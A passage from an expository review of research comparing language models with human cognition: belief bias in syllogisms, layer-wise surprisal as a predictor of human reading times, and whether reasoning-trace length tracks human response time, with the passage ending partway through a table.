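The most relevant intervention concerns how belief interferes with logic in syllogisms. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on syllogisms with true or false conclusions. Without a reasoning trace, Qwen2.5-32B recognized every valid argument with a true conclusion, but only 61 percent of valid arguments with a false one. It correctly rejected 98 percent of invalid arguments with a false conclusion and 68 percent of those with a true one.

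To find out how the models represent validity, the researchers averaged the lists of numbers for arguments that a model judged valid, did the same for those it judged invalid, and subtracted the second average from the first:

v = average(valid) − average(invalid)

Adding v at the same layer pushes the model towards "valid", and subtracting it pushes the model towards "invalid". A second direction was computed in the same way from statements that the model judged true or false. In late layers, each direction could reverse nearly all of the judgments it was meant to control, but in early layers it reversed almost none.

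The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64 in the two main models, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The control, a direction for whether a request is harmful, was much less similar to the validity direction. Adding the truth direction changed models' judgments of validity, so a signal that a conclusion is true can cause a model to judge the argument for it valid. Belief also interfered more with logical judgments in models whose two directions were more similar.

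This account of the error is better supported than the one based on the layer curves, because it identifies something in the model that changes the answer. Both directions work best at similar depths, and the interference comes from their overlap, so the account doesn't need a first stage in which belief dominates and a second in which logic takes over. In this respect it is closer to De Neys's theory, where two answers can be active together, than to the corrective theory, although nothing in the experiment corresponds to his threshold for starting to deliberate.

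Belief may still have an influence in early layers, even though the measured effect there is weak. Bertolazzi and colleagues changed the list only for the last token before the answer, and early in the model much of the relevant information may still be in the lists for the tokens of the premises and the conclusion. An early influence could reach the answer through those tokens without appearing in the steering results or the logit-lens curve.

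## Predicting how long people look at each word

Researchers can compare people with a model's layers on only a few dozen questions about capitals and animals. Reading gives them thousands of items, because an eye tracker records how long a person looks at each word and a model produces a probability for the same word. Reading is also fast and largely automatic, and a skilled adult usually spends less than a quarter of a second on a word.

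Researchers compare effort rather than answers, because readers don't have to answer anything. They check whether people slow down at words to which a model gives a low probability.

### Surprisal and reading time

Surprisal converts a word's probability in its context into a measure of how unexpected the word is:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. A probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, and one in a million gives about 20 bits. After "She spread butter on the", a model might assign 3 bits to "toast" and more than 20 to "violin". Some researchers use the natural logarithm and count in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If a model splits a word into several tokens, the word's surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals.

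According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, the effort of processing a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. Halving a word's probability should therefore add the same amount of time whether the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/512 to 1/1,024.

Researchers measure that effort in several ways:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| First fixation duration | How long the eyes rest on a word when they first land on it |
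| Gaze duration | All the time on the word before the eyes first leave it |
| Go-past time | Gaze duration plus any looking back before the eyes move past the word |
| Total reading time | All the time on the word, including later returns |
| Self-paced reading time | The time between key presses, when each press reveals the next word |
| Maze time | The time a person takes to choose which of two words continues the sentence |
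| N400 | A negative voltage at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears |

Long and rare words take longer to read, and they also tend to have high surprisal. To separate these influences, researchers fit a regression:

reading time = a + b₁ · length + b₂ · frequency + b₃ · surprisal + error

They usually add the same quantities for the one or two words before, because difficulty with one word often slows people down on the next. They then fit the regression again without the current word's surprisal and compare the two log likelihoods, which measure how probable each regression makes the observed times:

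gain = log likelihood with surprisal − log likelihood without it

Many studies, including *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), score models by this gain. The gain per word is small, so researchers often give it in thousandths of a nat, or millinats. In an ordinary linear regression, a gain of 10 millinats per word means that surprisal explains about 2 percent of the variation left unexplained by the other predictors.

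### Why larger models predicted reading times worse

For years, models that predicted the next word better also predicted reading times better, but this stopped being true as models grew. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Their human data came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace and ten people whose eye movements were tracked as they read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and each larger model did worse than the one before.

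The larger models assigned too little surprisal to nouns and adjectives, especially names. For example, a model trained on thousands of articles about Pakistan may give "Rawalpindi" a high probability in a sentence where most readers would slow down. The regression then predicts too little time for the name and compensates by predicting too much for words such as "would" and "and".

The amount of training matters as well as the size of the model. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) reports that most models matched readers best after about two billion tokens of training, and matched them less well after that. Two billion tokens is less than 1 percent of the training the Pythia models received. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) cites an experiment in which the effect persisted after researchers filtered the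 test texts out of the training data, which is evidence against the explanation that the larger models had seen those texts before.

### Predictions from intermediate layers

All these comparisons used surprisal from the final layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues instead used the logit lens to calculate surprisal at every layer of 21 models, and tested each layer's values on 15 sets of human data. The table shows gains in millinats for two pairs of measures. The measures in the first pair were taken while people read the same stories, and those in the second were taken from the same readers at the same time.

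| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading, ten stories | 23.59 | 23.75 | 21.16 | 13.37 | 7.11 |
| Maze, same stories | 1.63 | 4.26 | 8.22 | 18.19 | 31.81 |
| Gaze duration, ZuCo dataset | 34.84 | 35.39 | 31.97 | 23.08 | 9.75 |
| N400, same readers | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Early layers predicted self-paced reading more than three times as well as the last layers. When the researchers used the best layer from each model, larger models generally did as well as smaller ones or better. They concluded that earlier researchers had underestimated large models by looking only at the output. The exception was the Maze task, where larger models predicted times for the ten stories worse than smaller ones did, whichever layer the researchers used.

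Gaze duration and self-paced reading matched earlier layers than the N400 and the Maze task did. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that the order of layers parallels the order of human processing, with fast responses corresponding to early layers. The N400 evidence from the ZuCo data is weak, because even the best layers hardly predicted the N400 there. The Maze task requires people to compare two words with the sentence so far, so its match with late layers may reflect heavier use of context than in ordinary reading, rather than slower responses. When the team added other measures, such as second-pass gaze duration, they couldn't confirm that slower responses go with later layers.

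Results from 13 languages were mixed too. The last layer rarely gave the best predictions, but the best layers came later than in English, and larger models still did worse in several languages.

In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) raise a more basic objection. They point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset and then scored it on the same data. With enough layers to choose from, one may fit well by chance. This could also favor large models, because the deepest model in the study has 64 layers and the shallowest has six.

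Chance can't easily explain the whole result, though, because the advantage usually didn't depend on picking one layer that happened to score well. In models with a billion parameters or more, typically around 80 percent of the internal layers beat the best final-layer score in their model family, although the share was much lower for some models.

Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, tested the objection on 12 newer models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using eye-tracking data from people reading 12 texts in English as a second language. They chose a layer using 11 of the texts and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this until they had tested on every text. They did this separately for readers with large and small vocabularies, which made 24 comparisons. In 21 of them, the chosen layer predicted how long people looked at each word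 better than the final layer did.

So the advantage carries over to new texts, but it is tiny. In the most favorable case, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average prediction error fell from 8.89 to 8.67 hundredths of a log unit. Without surprisal, it was 8.96.

Hayakawa and Saggion also measured how deep in a model the predictive power was concentrated, on a scale from 0 to 1. For first-pass gaze duration, it was concentrated 0.024 deeper on average for readers with small vocabularies than for those with large ones. Readers with small vocabularies recognize words less automatically and may therefore rely more on context, which later layers tend to encode. That explanation is reasonable, but the difference is less than one layer in a 32-layer model. The shift between gaze duration and total reading time was larger, at 0.050 for readers with large vocabularies and 0.030 for the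 others. Hayakawa and Saggion caution against matching particular layers to stages of human thought.

### Using everything in a layer

A layer contains more information than its prediction of the next word. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) used a layer's whole representation of a word, which is the full list of numbers the layer holds for it. Their main model was mGPT, a multilingual model with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers per word in each layer. They fitted regressions to eye-tracking data in five languages and tested them on passages not used in the fitting.

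The table shows how much each predictor reduces squared error compared with a regression that includes neither. The first number in each cell is for surprisal, and the second is for the representation from the best layer. Higher numbers are better, but they can only be compared within a column, because longer times allow larger errors.

| Readers | First fixation | Gaze duration | Total reading time |
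|---|---|---|---|
| English, Provo dataset | 2 / 18 | 40 / 57 | 291 / 198 |
| English, MECO dataset | 11 / 28 | 51 / 140 | 605 / 915 |
| Greek | 4 / 5 | 276 / 159 | 1,080 / 914 |
| Hebrew | 5 / 18 | 51 / 21 | 622 / 1,432 |
| Russian | 19 / 22 | 89 / 4 | 620 / 438 |
| Turkish | 3 / −4 | 187 / −14 | 1,643 / 973 |

Representations predicted first fixations better than surprisal did in every language except Turkish, and the best layer was usually the second of the 24. This fits the idea that early layers resemble early processing. But representations predicted gaze duration, also an early measure, better than surprisal only in English. For total reading time, surprisal was the better predictor in four of the six datasets.

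The choice of layer is again a problem, because Tsipidi and colleagues report whichever of the 24 layers did best on the test passages but tested ordinary surprisal only once.

Tsipidi and colleagues' results also seem to contradict those of Kuribayashi and colleagues, because surprisal from the logit lens predicted reading times best near the last layer of mGPT. They suggest that the model's size explains the difference, since the advantage of earlier layers had appeared mainly in larger models and mGPT has only 1.3 billion parameters. The early layers of mGPT still contain information about reading times that is missing from their predictions of the next word.

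The numbers a language model computes for each word may predict reading times for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) compared trained models with untrained ones, whose parameters are still random. An untrained network can't predict the next word, but it does compute a list of numbers for each word, and earlier words influence that list. A regression can use these numbers to capture regularities in the text. Untrained networks predicted both reading times and brain scans, and larger ones did better on most datasets because they produced more numbers for each word. On most of the five datasets, training added almost nothing once models had a few billion parameters.

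Tsipidi and colleagues didn't have the computing power to compare mGPT with an untrained version. They shuffled the reading times instead, and most of the predictions got significantly worse. This rules out a purely random match, but an untrained mGPT might still have done as well as the trained one.

### The depth at which a prediction settles

Riccio and Maturo (2026) tried to measure the course of processing more directly. They used the tuned lens to follow the surprisal of each word through the layers and summarized where it changes in one number, the resolution depth:

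D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the surprisal after layer i, and vᵢ is the position of that layer's midpoint on a scale from 0 to 1. D is therefore the average position of the changes in surprisal, weighted by their size.

Suppose a model has four layers, whose midpoints are at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. One word's surprisal starts at 10 bits and falls to 6, 4, 3 and 3 over the four layers. The drops are 4, 2, 1 and 0, which gives a D of about 0.27. Another word's surprisal also starts at 10 bits but goes to 10, 9, 7 and 3, which gives a D of about 0.73. Both words end with the same surprisal, so surprisal theory predicts that people will read them equally fast. If people take longer over the second word, either something about how the prediction forms across layers matters for reading time, or final-layer surprisal is a poor estimate of what readers expect.

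The test used ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and 81,957 words from eight English datasets. The regression already included word length, word frequency, final-layer surprisal, the total change across layers, and surprisal from the best single layer. Riccio and Maturo chose that layer using only the fitting data and scored everything on held-out texts, so they avoided the problem they had criticized.

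People read late-settling words, and the words that followed them, more slowly. Adding D improved the prediction by 0.26 millinats per word. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, and four untrained networks didn't produce it.

The effect of D is extremely small. Surprisal contributed 12.05 millinats, about 46 times as much as D. Even for GPT-2 on the OneStop dataset, one of the strongest results, a typical difference in D lengthened the go-past time by 0.6 to 1.3 percent, or roughly 2 to 3 milliseconds on a word that takes 250 milliseconds.

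The gain also varied across datasets. For GPT-2 it depended on OneStop, and for Pythia it depended on Natural Stories. GECO, in which people read an Agatha Christie novel, had the most words but showed almost no effect. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of all possible ones, the average gain was 0.07 and could easily have been zero. The comparison with shuffled layers was more consistent, with D ahead in seven of the eight datasets.

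Other results make it less clear that the order of the layers matters. A word's average surprisal across all layers stays the same if the layers in the middle change places, yet it improved the prediction by 0.14 millinats. Once the regression included this average, D added only 0.10 millinats, which was no longer statistically significant. Riccio and Maturo accept that the average may be a better estimate of what readers expect. The other possibility is that words requiring more computation take people longer to read, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

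They also tried two measures more similar to the time to decision that Hu and colleagues used for questions with a tempting answer. One was the layer from which the model's top prediction no longer changes, and the other was the depth after which surprisal stays close to its final value. Neither predicted reading times. A measure that seems useful when people choose between two possible capitals may therefore not work for reading, where they don't choose anything.

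### Simple word statistics

The match between early layers and fast reading may have a simpler explanation. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from only the previous n − 1. A bigram model uses only the previous word, so it gives "butter" a high probability after "peanut", whatever the rest of the sentence is about.

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that simple n-gram statistics shape reading times. They calculated n-gram surprisal from six text collections, the largest with trillions of tokens. Surprisal from single-word frequencies and from bigrams correlated most strongly with reading times, and the correlation fell with each longer n-gram.

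They then followed three families of neural models through training. At each stage, they measured how closely a model's surprisal matched bigram surprisal and how well it predicted reading times. These two measures rose and fell together, with a correlation for gaze duration of at least 0.97 in every family on both the Provo and GECO datasets. The Pythia models most resembled bigrams and trigrams after about two billion tokens of training, which is also when their surprisal best predicted reading times.

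Such a high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because successive stages of one model are not independent, and any two quantities that rise early in training and fall later will correlate strongly. Michaelov and Levy also didn't first remove the effects of word length and frequency, so part of the match may come from people reading short, common words quickly. At their best, the neural models predicted reading times slightly better than n-grams did, so n-grams can't be the full explanation.

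The timing of eye movements makes the idea more plausible. Planning an eye movement takes at least 110 milliseconds, so a reader who spends 250 milliseconds on a word must start planning to leave it within the first 140. The N400 response to the previous word is still under way then. The reader probably hasn't fully worked out the meaning of the sentence so far, so any prediction must rely on something shallower, such as which word came before.

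This could also account for Kuribayashi and colleagues' findings. They found that surprisal in early layers resembled bigram surprisal, and that this resemblance declined steadily with depth. Their regression controlled for word frequency but not for bigrams. Early layers may therefore predict gaze duration because they contain simple word statistics, not because they resemble the first stage of human reading. Riccio and Maturo did control for bigrams, and the effect that remained was very small.

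### From reading to intuitive judgment

Responding quickly to a word is different from answering a question intuitively. Surprisal depends only on the probability of the word that appears. If "toast" has a probability of 1/8, its surprisal is 3 bits whether the other 7/8 belongs to one other word or is spread over thousands. A match between surprisal and reading time therefore can't show that two answers were competing in either people or models.

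Some sentences do set up something like a competitor item. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers first take "raced" as the main verb and have to revise that interpretation when they reach "fell". Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence. Oh and Schuler cite other researchers who found that final-layer surprisal severely underestimates how much such sentences slow people down.

According to Riccio and Maturo, a 2026 follow-up by Kuribayashi's team found that a model's later layers matched reading times better in passages with difficult grammar, the reverse of the pattern for ordinary text. The change in a word's probability between the first and last layers also improved predictions for garden-path sentences. That change bears more directly on whether models revise a first answer as people do, though it needn't mean that the model first had the wrong interpretation.

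Reading research can also improve experiments on judgment. If one version of a problem contains less predictable words than another, people may take longer to read it even if they find the reasoning equally easy. Researchers can use surprisal to estimate this extra reading time before attributing the delay to deliberation.

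## Comparing human response time with the length of a model's reasoning

Surprisal suits single words, which people read in a fraction of a second. For problems that take people several seconds or minutes, researchers instead count the tokens a model writes before it answers.

To compare the two, researchers give the same items to people and to a model. They average the response times of everyone who answered an item and count the tokens in the model's trace for it. They then take logarithms of both numbers and correlate them across items:

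r = corr(log tokensᵢ, log timeᵢ)

The logarithms keep a few very long responses from dominating the result. They also turn equal ratios into equal steps. Suppose three problems take people 5, 10 and 20 seconds, and a model writes 100, 400 and 1,600 tokens of reasoning about them. From each problem to the next, the response time doubles and the number of tokens quadruples. The correlation between the logarithms is exactly 1, although reasoning length grows much faster than response time. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean that the two increase with difficulty at the same rate.

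Researchers calculate the correlation both within tasks and across them. Within a task, each data point is one item, such as a syllogism, and the correlation shows whether the model writes more about the items that take people longer. Across tasks, each point is a task's average, and the correlation shows whether the model writes more about the types of problem that take people longer. The correlation could be high across tasks and absent within them, for example if a model always wrote more about syllogisms than about sums but no more about hard syllogisms than easy ones.

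### Seven reasoning tasks

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, made both comparisons on seven tasks with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reused six of those tasks in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The table gives the figures from Hu, Peng and colleagues, who ran R1 themselves.

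| Task | What people and models have to do | Items | People | Correct, people | Correct, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric arithmetic | Calculate with digits | 84 | 60 for both formats | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Verbal arithmetic | Calculate with numbers in words | 84 | 60 for both formats | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Syllogisms | Judge formal deductions | 32 | 24 | 84.6% | 100.0% |
| Logic | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 | 83.9% | 100.0% |
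| Relational reasoning | Combine relations, such as A > B and B > C | 84 | 310 | 72.1% | 94.2% |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judge everyday causes | 144 | 58 | 81.6% | 88.9% |

The seventh task uses puzzles from the ARC challenge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids linked by the same rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares the length of R1's reasoning traces with human response time on seven tasks. The correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across them. Five other open reasoning models showed the same pattern.

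The correlation of 0.57 is more informative. It accounts for about a third of the variation in response time between items of the same type, which is a lot for a model that nobody trained to match human timing. It is also an average of quite different results, which range from 0.34 to 0.89 for individual tasks (Davidson, 2026, *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*). Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed the data for the grid puzzles and found lower rank correlations, from 0.16 to 0.30, for five reasoning models.

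The higher correlation, 0.97, rests on only seven tasks, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to nearly 1. The tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and the grid puzzles were the most demanding, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Any measure that puts arithmetic at one end and grid puzzles at the other will correlate well with human time. When Hu and Wang left out the grid puzzles and tested two of OpenAI's open models, the correlation across the remaining six tasks was still about 0.89.

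Hu, Peng and colleagues compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek turned into R1 through reinforcement learning. V3 isn't a reasoning model, but it can write out its steps, so the length of its whole output can serve as the measure of reasoning length. Across the six tasks, the average correlation with human time was 0.56 for V3 and 0.64 for R1, so most of the match was present before the reinforcement learning.

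They also tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's traces. These averaged 0.34, while the closest instruct models without that training averaged 0.53. So a model can learn to write long traces in R1's style without learning to write more about the problems that take people longer.

Fedorenko, who led the MIT team, and de Varda see the match as one way in which reasoning models think like people, but they don't think it shows that the models recreate human intelligence. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, dispute even this limited similarity, arguing that nobody had shown that the extra tokens contribute to the reasoning.

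### The influence of problem length

Trace length and response time might correlate simply because some problems are longer than others. People take longer to read a longer problem, and a model may write more about it because there is more to restate and go through. The two measures would then correlate even if every problem were equally difficult.

Researchers deal with this by calculating a partial correlation. They predict response time from problem length and keep only the part that the prediction misses, so a problem that took people longer than its length would suggest gets a positive value. They do the same for trace length and then correlate what is left of each. The result follows from the three ordinary correlations:

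r(tokens, time | length) = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between tokens and time, r₂ between length and time, and r₃ between length and tokens. Suppose they are 0.60, 0.67 and 0.50. The numerator is 0.60 − 0.67 × 0.50 = 0.265. The denominator is the square root of 0.551 × 0.75, or about 0.643. The partial correlation is 0.265 / 0.643, or about 0.41, which is roughly two thirds of the original correlation.

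How much of the correlation remains after controlling for problem length depends heavily on r₃, the correlation between problem length and token count. If r₃ were 0.90 instead of 0.50, the numerator would be 0.60 − 0.603, and practically nothing would be left. The original 0.60 would be the same in both cases, so it means little without knowing r₃.

Correcting for problem length can also remove some genuine difficulty. A relational problem with four premises is longer than one with two, but it is also harder because there are more relations to combine. The correction also leaves in place other influences on both measures, such as unfamiliar words, which may slow a reader and lead a model to spell out what they mean. The corrected figure is a better estimate than the raw one, but it still doesn't measure reasoning alone.

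### Choosing the better explanation

In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) used abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation of incomplete evidence, to avoid problems whose form hints at their difficulty. Some types of syllogism, for example, are reliably harder than others, and a model could have learned from its training text to write more about those, whether or not it needs to.

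In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the second is better. In every item, the two explanations differ in length by at most one word, and a language model was used to filter out the easy pairs.

Each of 120 people answered 40 of the 160 items. They had no time limit but were told to answer as quickly as they could while staying accurate, and they answered 78.8 percent of the items correctly. Item length correlated with response time at 0.669, so reading accounted for much of the time. Arthur therefore reports only partial correlations, which the table shows for models that always picked the most probable next token.

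| Model | Correlation with human time, controlling for length | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.55 | 82.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.41 | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.36 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.30 | 88.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.26 | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 0.20 | 83.8% |

The length of each model's reasoning predicted human response time to some degree. The differences between models are hard to explain, because they don't follow size or accuracy. GPT-OSS, with 20 billion parameters, matched human times better than R1 and Kimi K2, which are more than thirty times as large. The model that matched them best gave the fewest correct answers, and R1, which gave the most, came fourth.

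V3 came last, and Arthur concludes that the traces of reasoning models capture something that ordinary text generation doesn't. The evidence for this is thin, because the gap between R1 and V3, the most direct comparison, was not statistically significant. Arthur makes the plausible but untested suggestion that V3 can handle everyday scenarios without special training because they are so common in training text, and that harder problems would separate the two models.

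These correlations may understate the relationship, because the length of a single trace is a noisy measure. Arthur had three models answer each item 10 or 25 times, with some randomness in their word choice, and averaged the trace lengths. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B. The rise for R1 was smaller and not significant. Researchers average human response times over many people for the same reason, so comparing that average with one trace puts the model at a disadvantage.

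The models and people also tended to fail on the same items. People answered 82.5 percent of items correctly where R1 was right, but only 47.8 percent where it was wrong. With two options, 47.8 percent is no better than guessing, so on these items people had either no good basis for choosing or one that misled them. Two almost equally plausible explanations would take longer to compare by any method.

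### Choosing the more offensive post

Response time and trace length can also reflect the difficulty of a judgment that has no correct answer. Davidson showed 1,854 American adults 15 pairs each of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs, presented as images.

Davidson set the difficulty of each choice between two posts in advance, whereas researchers in the earlier studies had to infer difficulty from how people did. Each post contained either no slur or one of six types, ranging from a generic insult to a racist slur. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur, but if both contain the same slur, people have to decide by something else, such as the topic, the replies or the number of likes. All the posts were similar in length, so reading time can't explain much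 of the difference in response time.

People took 31 percent longer when both posts contained the same type of slur, or none, than when the types differed. The models' traces grew by much more:

| Model | Extra tokens, same type of slur | Correlation, single decisions | Correlation, 28 slur combinations | Correlation, 21 combinations of different types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
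| o3 | 107% | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4 | 222% | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 142% | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 306% | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Kimi-VL 16B | 194% | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

In the same data, the correlations for single decisions are tiny, while those for combinations of slurs are among the highest in this research. Only one person judged each pair, and the time a person takes over one pair depends on many things, including distractions. Davidson estimates that even a perfect measure of how each feature of the posts affects people on average would correlate with single decisions at only about 0.26.

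Each combination of slurs, by contrast, covers nearly a thousand decisions on average, so individual variation cancels out. But the high correlations also depend on grouping the decisions by something that makes them easier or harder. When Davidson sorted the decisions into 28 random groups instead, the average correlation stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

The length of a model's reasoning predicts quite well which kinds of decision take people longer, but it is a poor predictor of how long a particular person will take over a particular decision. This difference helps explain why de Varda and colleagues found a much higher correlation across tasks than within them.

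Davidson and two assistants also read summaries of Gemini's traces for 200 pairs. When the slurs differed, every summary mentioned them. When the slurs were the same, the summaries more often mentioned the topic (95 percent, against 78 percent when they differed), the likes and the replies. This fits the idea that the model can choose based on one striking difference and considers the other features when there isn't one. But these were summaries rather than the traces themselves, and the model may have chosen for other reasons.

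### Two meanings of "intuitive"

The task that de Varda and colleagues label intuitive reasoning consists of 144 short vignettes about social and physical causes, which people can judge from everyday experience without formal rules. "Intuitive" here describes what the reasoning is about and implies nothing about how long it takes. Psychologists use the word in the same sense when they speak of intuitive physics, the untaught understanding that lets someone see that a stack of plates is about to fall.

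In Hu and Wang's six-task version, the models wrote more tokens about the intuitive vignettes than about any other task, including formal logic. People's average response times correlated closely with the models' token counts across the six tasks, so the vignettes were probably among the slowest tasks for people too. Some of that time must have gone into reading, since a vignette is much longer than an arithmetic problem. People got nearly a fifth of the vignette answers wrong, compared with less than a twentieth in arithmetic.

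Judged by speed, simple arithmetic is the best candidate for fast thinking in the set. Most adults know the answer to 3 + 4 without working it out, though few people would call that intuitive reasoning.

A correlation on the intuitive task therefore shows only that the model writes more about the vignettes people spend longer on. It can't show that the model shares people's intuitive answers, meaning the first ones that come to mind.

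### What the correlations reveal about fast thinking

None of these studies tried to isolate fast thinking, either with a short deadline or by giving people a pattern to remember. Arthur's participants spent about 14 seconds per item (session length divided by number of items), and Davidson's took a median of 11.4 seconds per pair. Both are far longer than the three seconds that Bago and De Neys allowed.

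Response time combines the time a person takes to find an answer with the time they spend checking it. One person may think of an answer after four seconds and check it for another eight, while another may have no idea for 11 seconds and then click as soon as an answer comes. Both take 12 seconds, but only the first had an early answer. The length of a model's reasoning trace is also a total, so a match between the two measures can't show whether people and models start from the same first answer.

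The comparison leaves out answers that a reasoning model gives without writing a trace, which are the closest it comes to answering immediately. These answers have a token count of zero, and zero has no logarithm. o3 wrote no trace for 19 pairs of posts, so Davidson had to drop them.

The correlations can identify the items that fast thinking doesn't settle. In De Neys's theory, people start to deliberate when two answers come to mind with similar strength. Two posts with the same slur are a good example, and models write most about such pairs. This suggests that many of the same choices are hard for both people and models. The correlations don't show whether a model, like a person in this theory, first has two competing answers and writes more because they compete.

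A more direct test would use items from the two-response paradigm, for which researchers already know how often people change their first answer once they have time to think. If models reasoned at greater length on the items where people change their answers more often, and not just on items that take longer to read, that would link trace length to something that happens after a first answer. None of the studies here made that comparison.

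Davidson also checked whether the responses fall into separate fast and slow groups. For five of the six models, trace lengths formed two clusters, one short and one long, while human response times formed a single peak. The two clusters could reflect fast thinking and deliberation, but Davidson points out that a single process could also produce them if some pairs are easy and others hard. It is still odd that the models look more like the textbook picture of two systems than people do.

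People and models differ more clearly when their right and wrong answers are compared. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same grid puzzle and found that people took about 27 percent longer when they succeeded, whereas the models' traces were longer when they failed. The intuitive vignettes showed the same pattern, although the human difference was small and not statistically significant. On relational problems, the result depended on the method of analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors.

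Some people who failed a grid puzzle had apparently given up or settled for an early idea. Among the wrong attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. We would expect quick wrong answers from people who stop at their first thought, as most do with the bat-and-ball problem. The models tended to fail after writing at length. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same puzzle, and the data can't show what one model would do on a second try. But they do show that people and models can spend longer on the same problems overall and still go wrong in opposite ways, which a correlation across items would not reveal.

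## Whether the length of a reasoning trace measures effort

A longer reasoning trace always means more computation, but the extra computation may not improve the answer. A model might write 400 tokens about a problem because finding the solution requires them, or because it has learned to write that much about problems of that kind. Either explanation could account for the correlations de Varda and colleagues found between trace length and human response time. Only the first resembles effort in people, who take longer over a hard problem because they haven't solved it yet.

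### Accuracy with shorter traces

Vankov and colleagues tested this by varying how much a model writes. They gave six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks to GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. Their five conditions included low, medium and high effort, and no trace. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks. If the model did its reasoning by writing tokens, it should have made more mistakes when it wrote fewer of them.

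They also compared people and the model on 12 sums that used one-digit or two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about as many tokens for both. Another complaint was that models write long traces about trivial problems. Hu and Wang give 2 + 2 as an example in their account of the exchange. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models have learned from training examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions. A model could then write more tokens for harder problems without needing them.

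De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length reflects the main things that make a problem complex. Drawing on this reply, Hu and Wang attribute the 2 + 2 example to a floor effect: token counts rise with complexity, but trivial sums are at the bottom of the range. This may explain why one-digit and two-digit sums have similar token counts, but not why a trace about 2 + 2 is long.

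The accuracy test also has a weakness, because its tasks are easy for reasoning models (R1 averaged 97.2 percent). If a model can already answer an item without a trace, a longer trace can't improve its score, so the result may mostly reflect how easy the tasks are.

Harder questions give a different result. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-OSS-120B, on 198 difficult science questions and about 12,000 questions from a broader exam. They had each model write a trace, cut it off at every tenth of its length, fed each partial trace back and made the model answer immediately. On the science questions, the models answered 31 to 42 percent correctly with no trace and 49 to 73 percent with the full trace.

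The team then replaced the traces with other text of the same length. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with no trace, across all five models and both sets of questions.

| What the model received | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Its own full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| A trace about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
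| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

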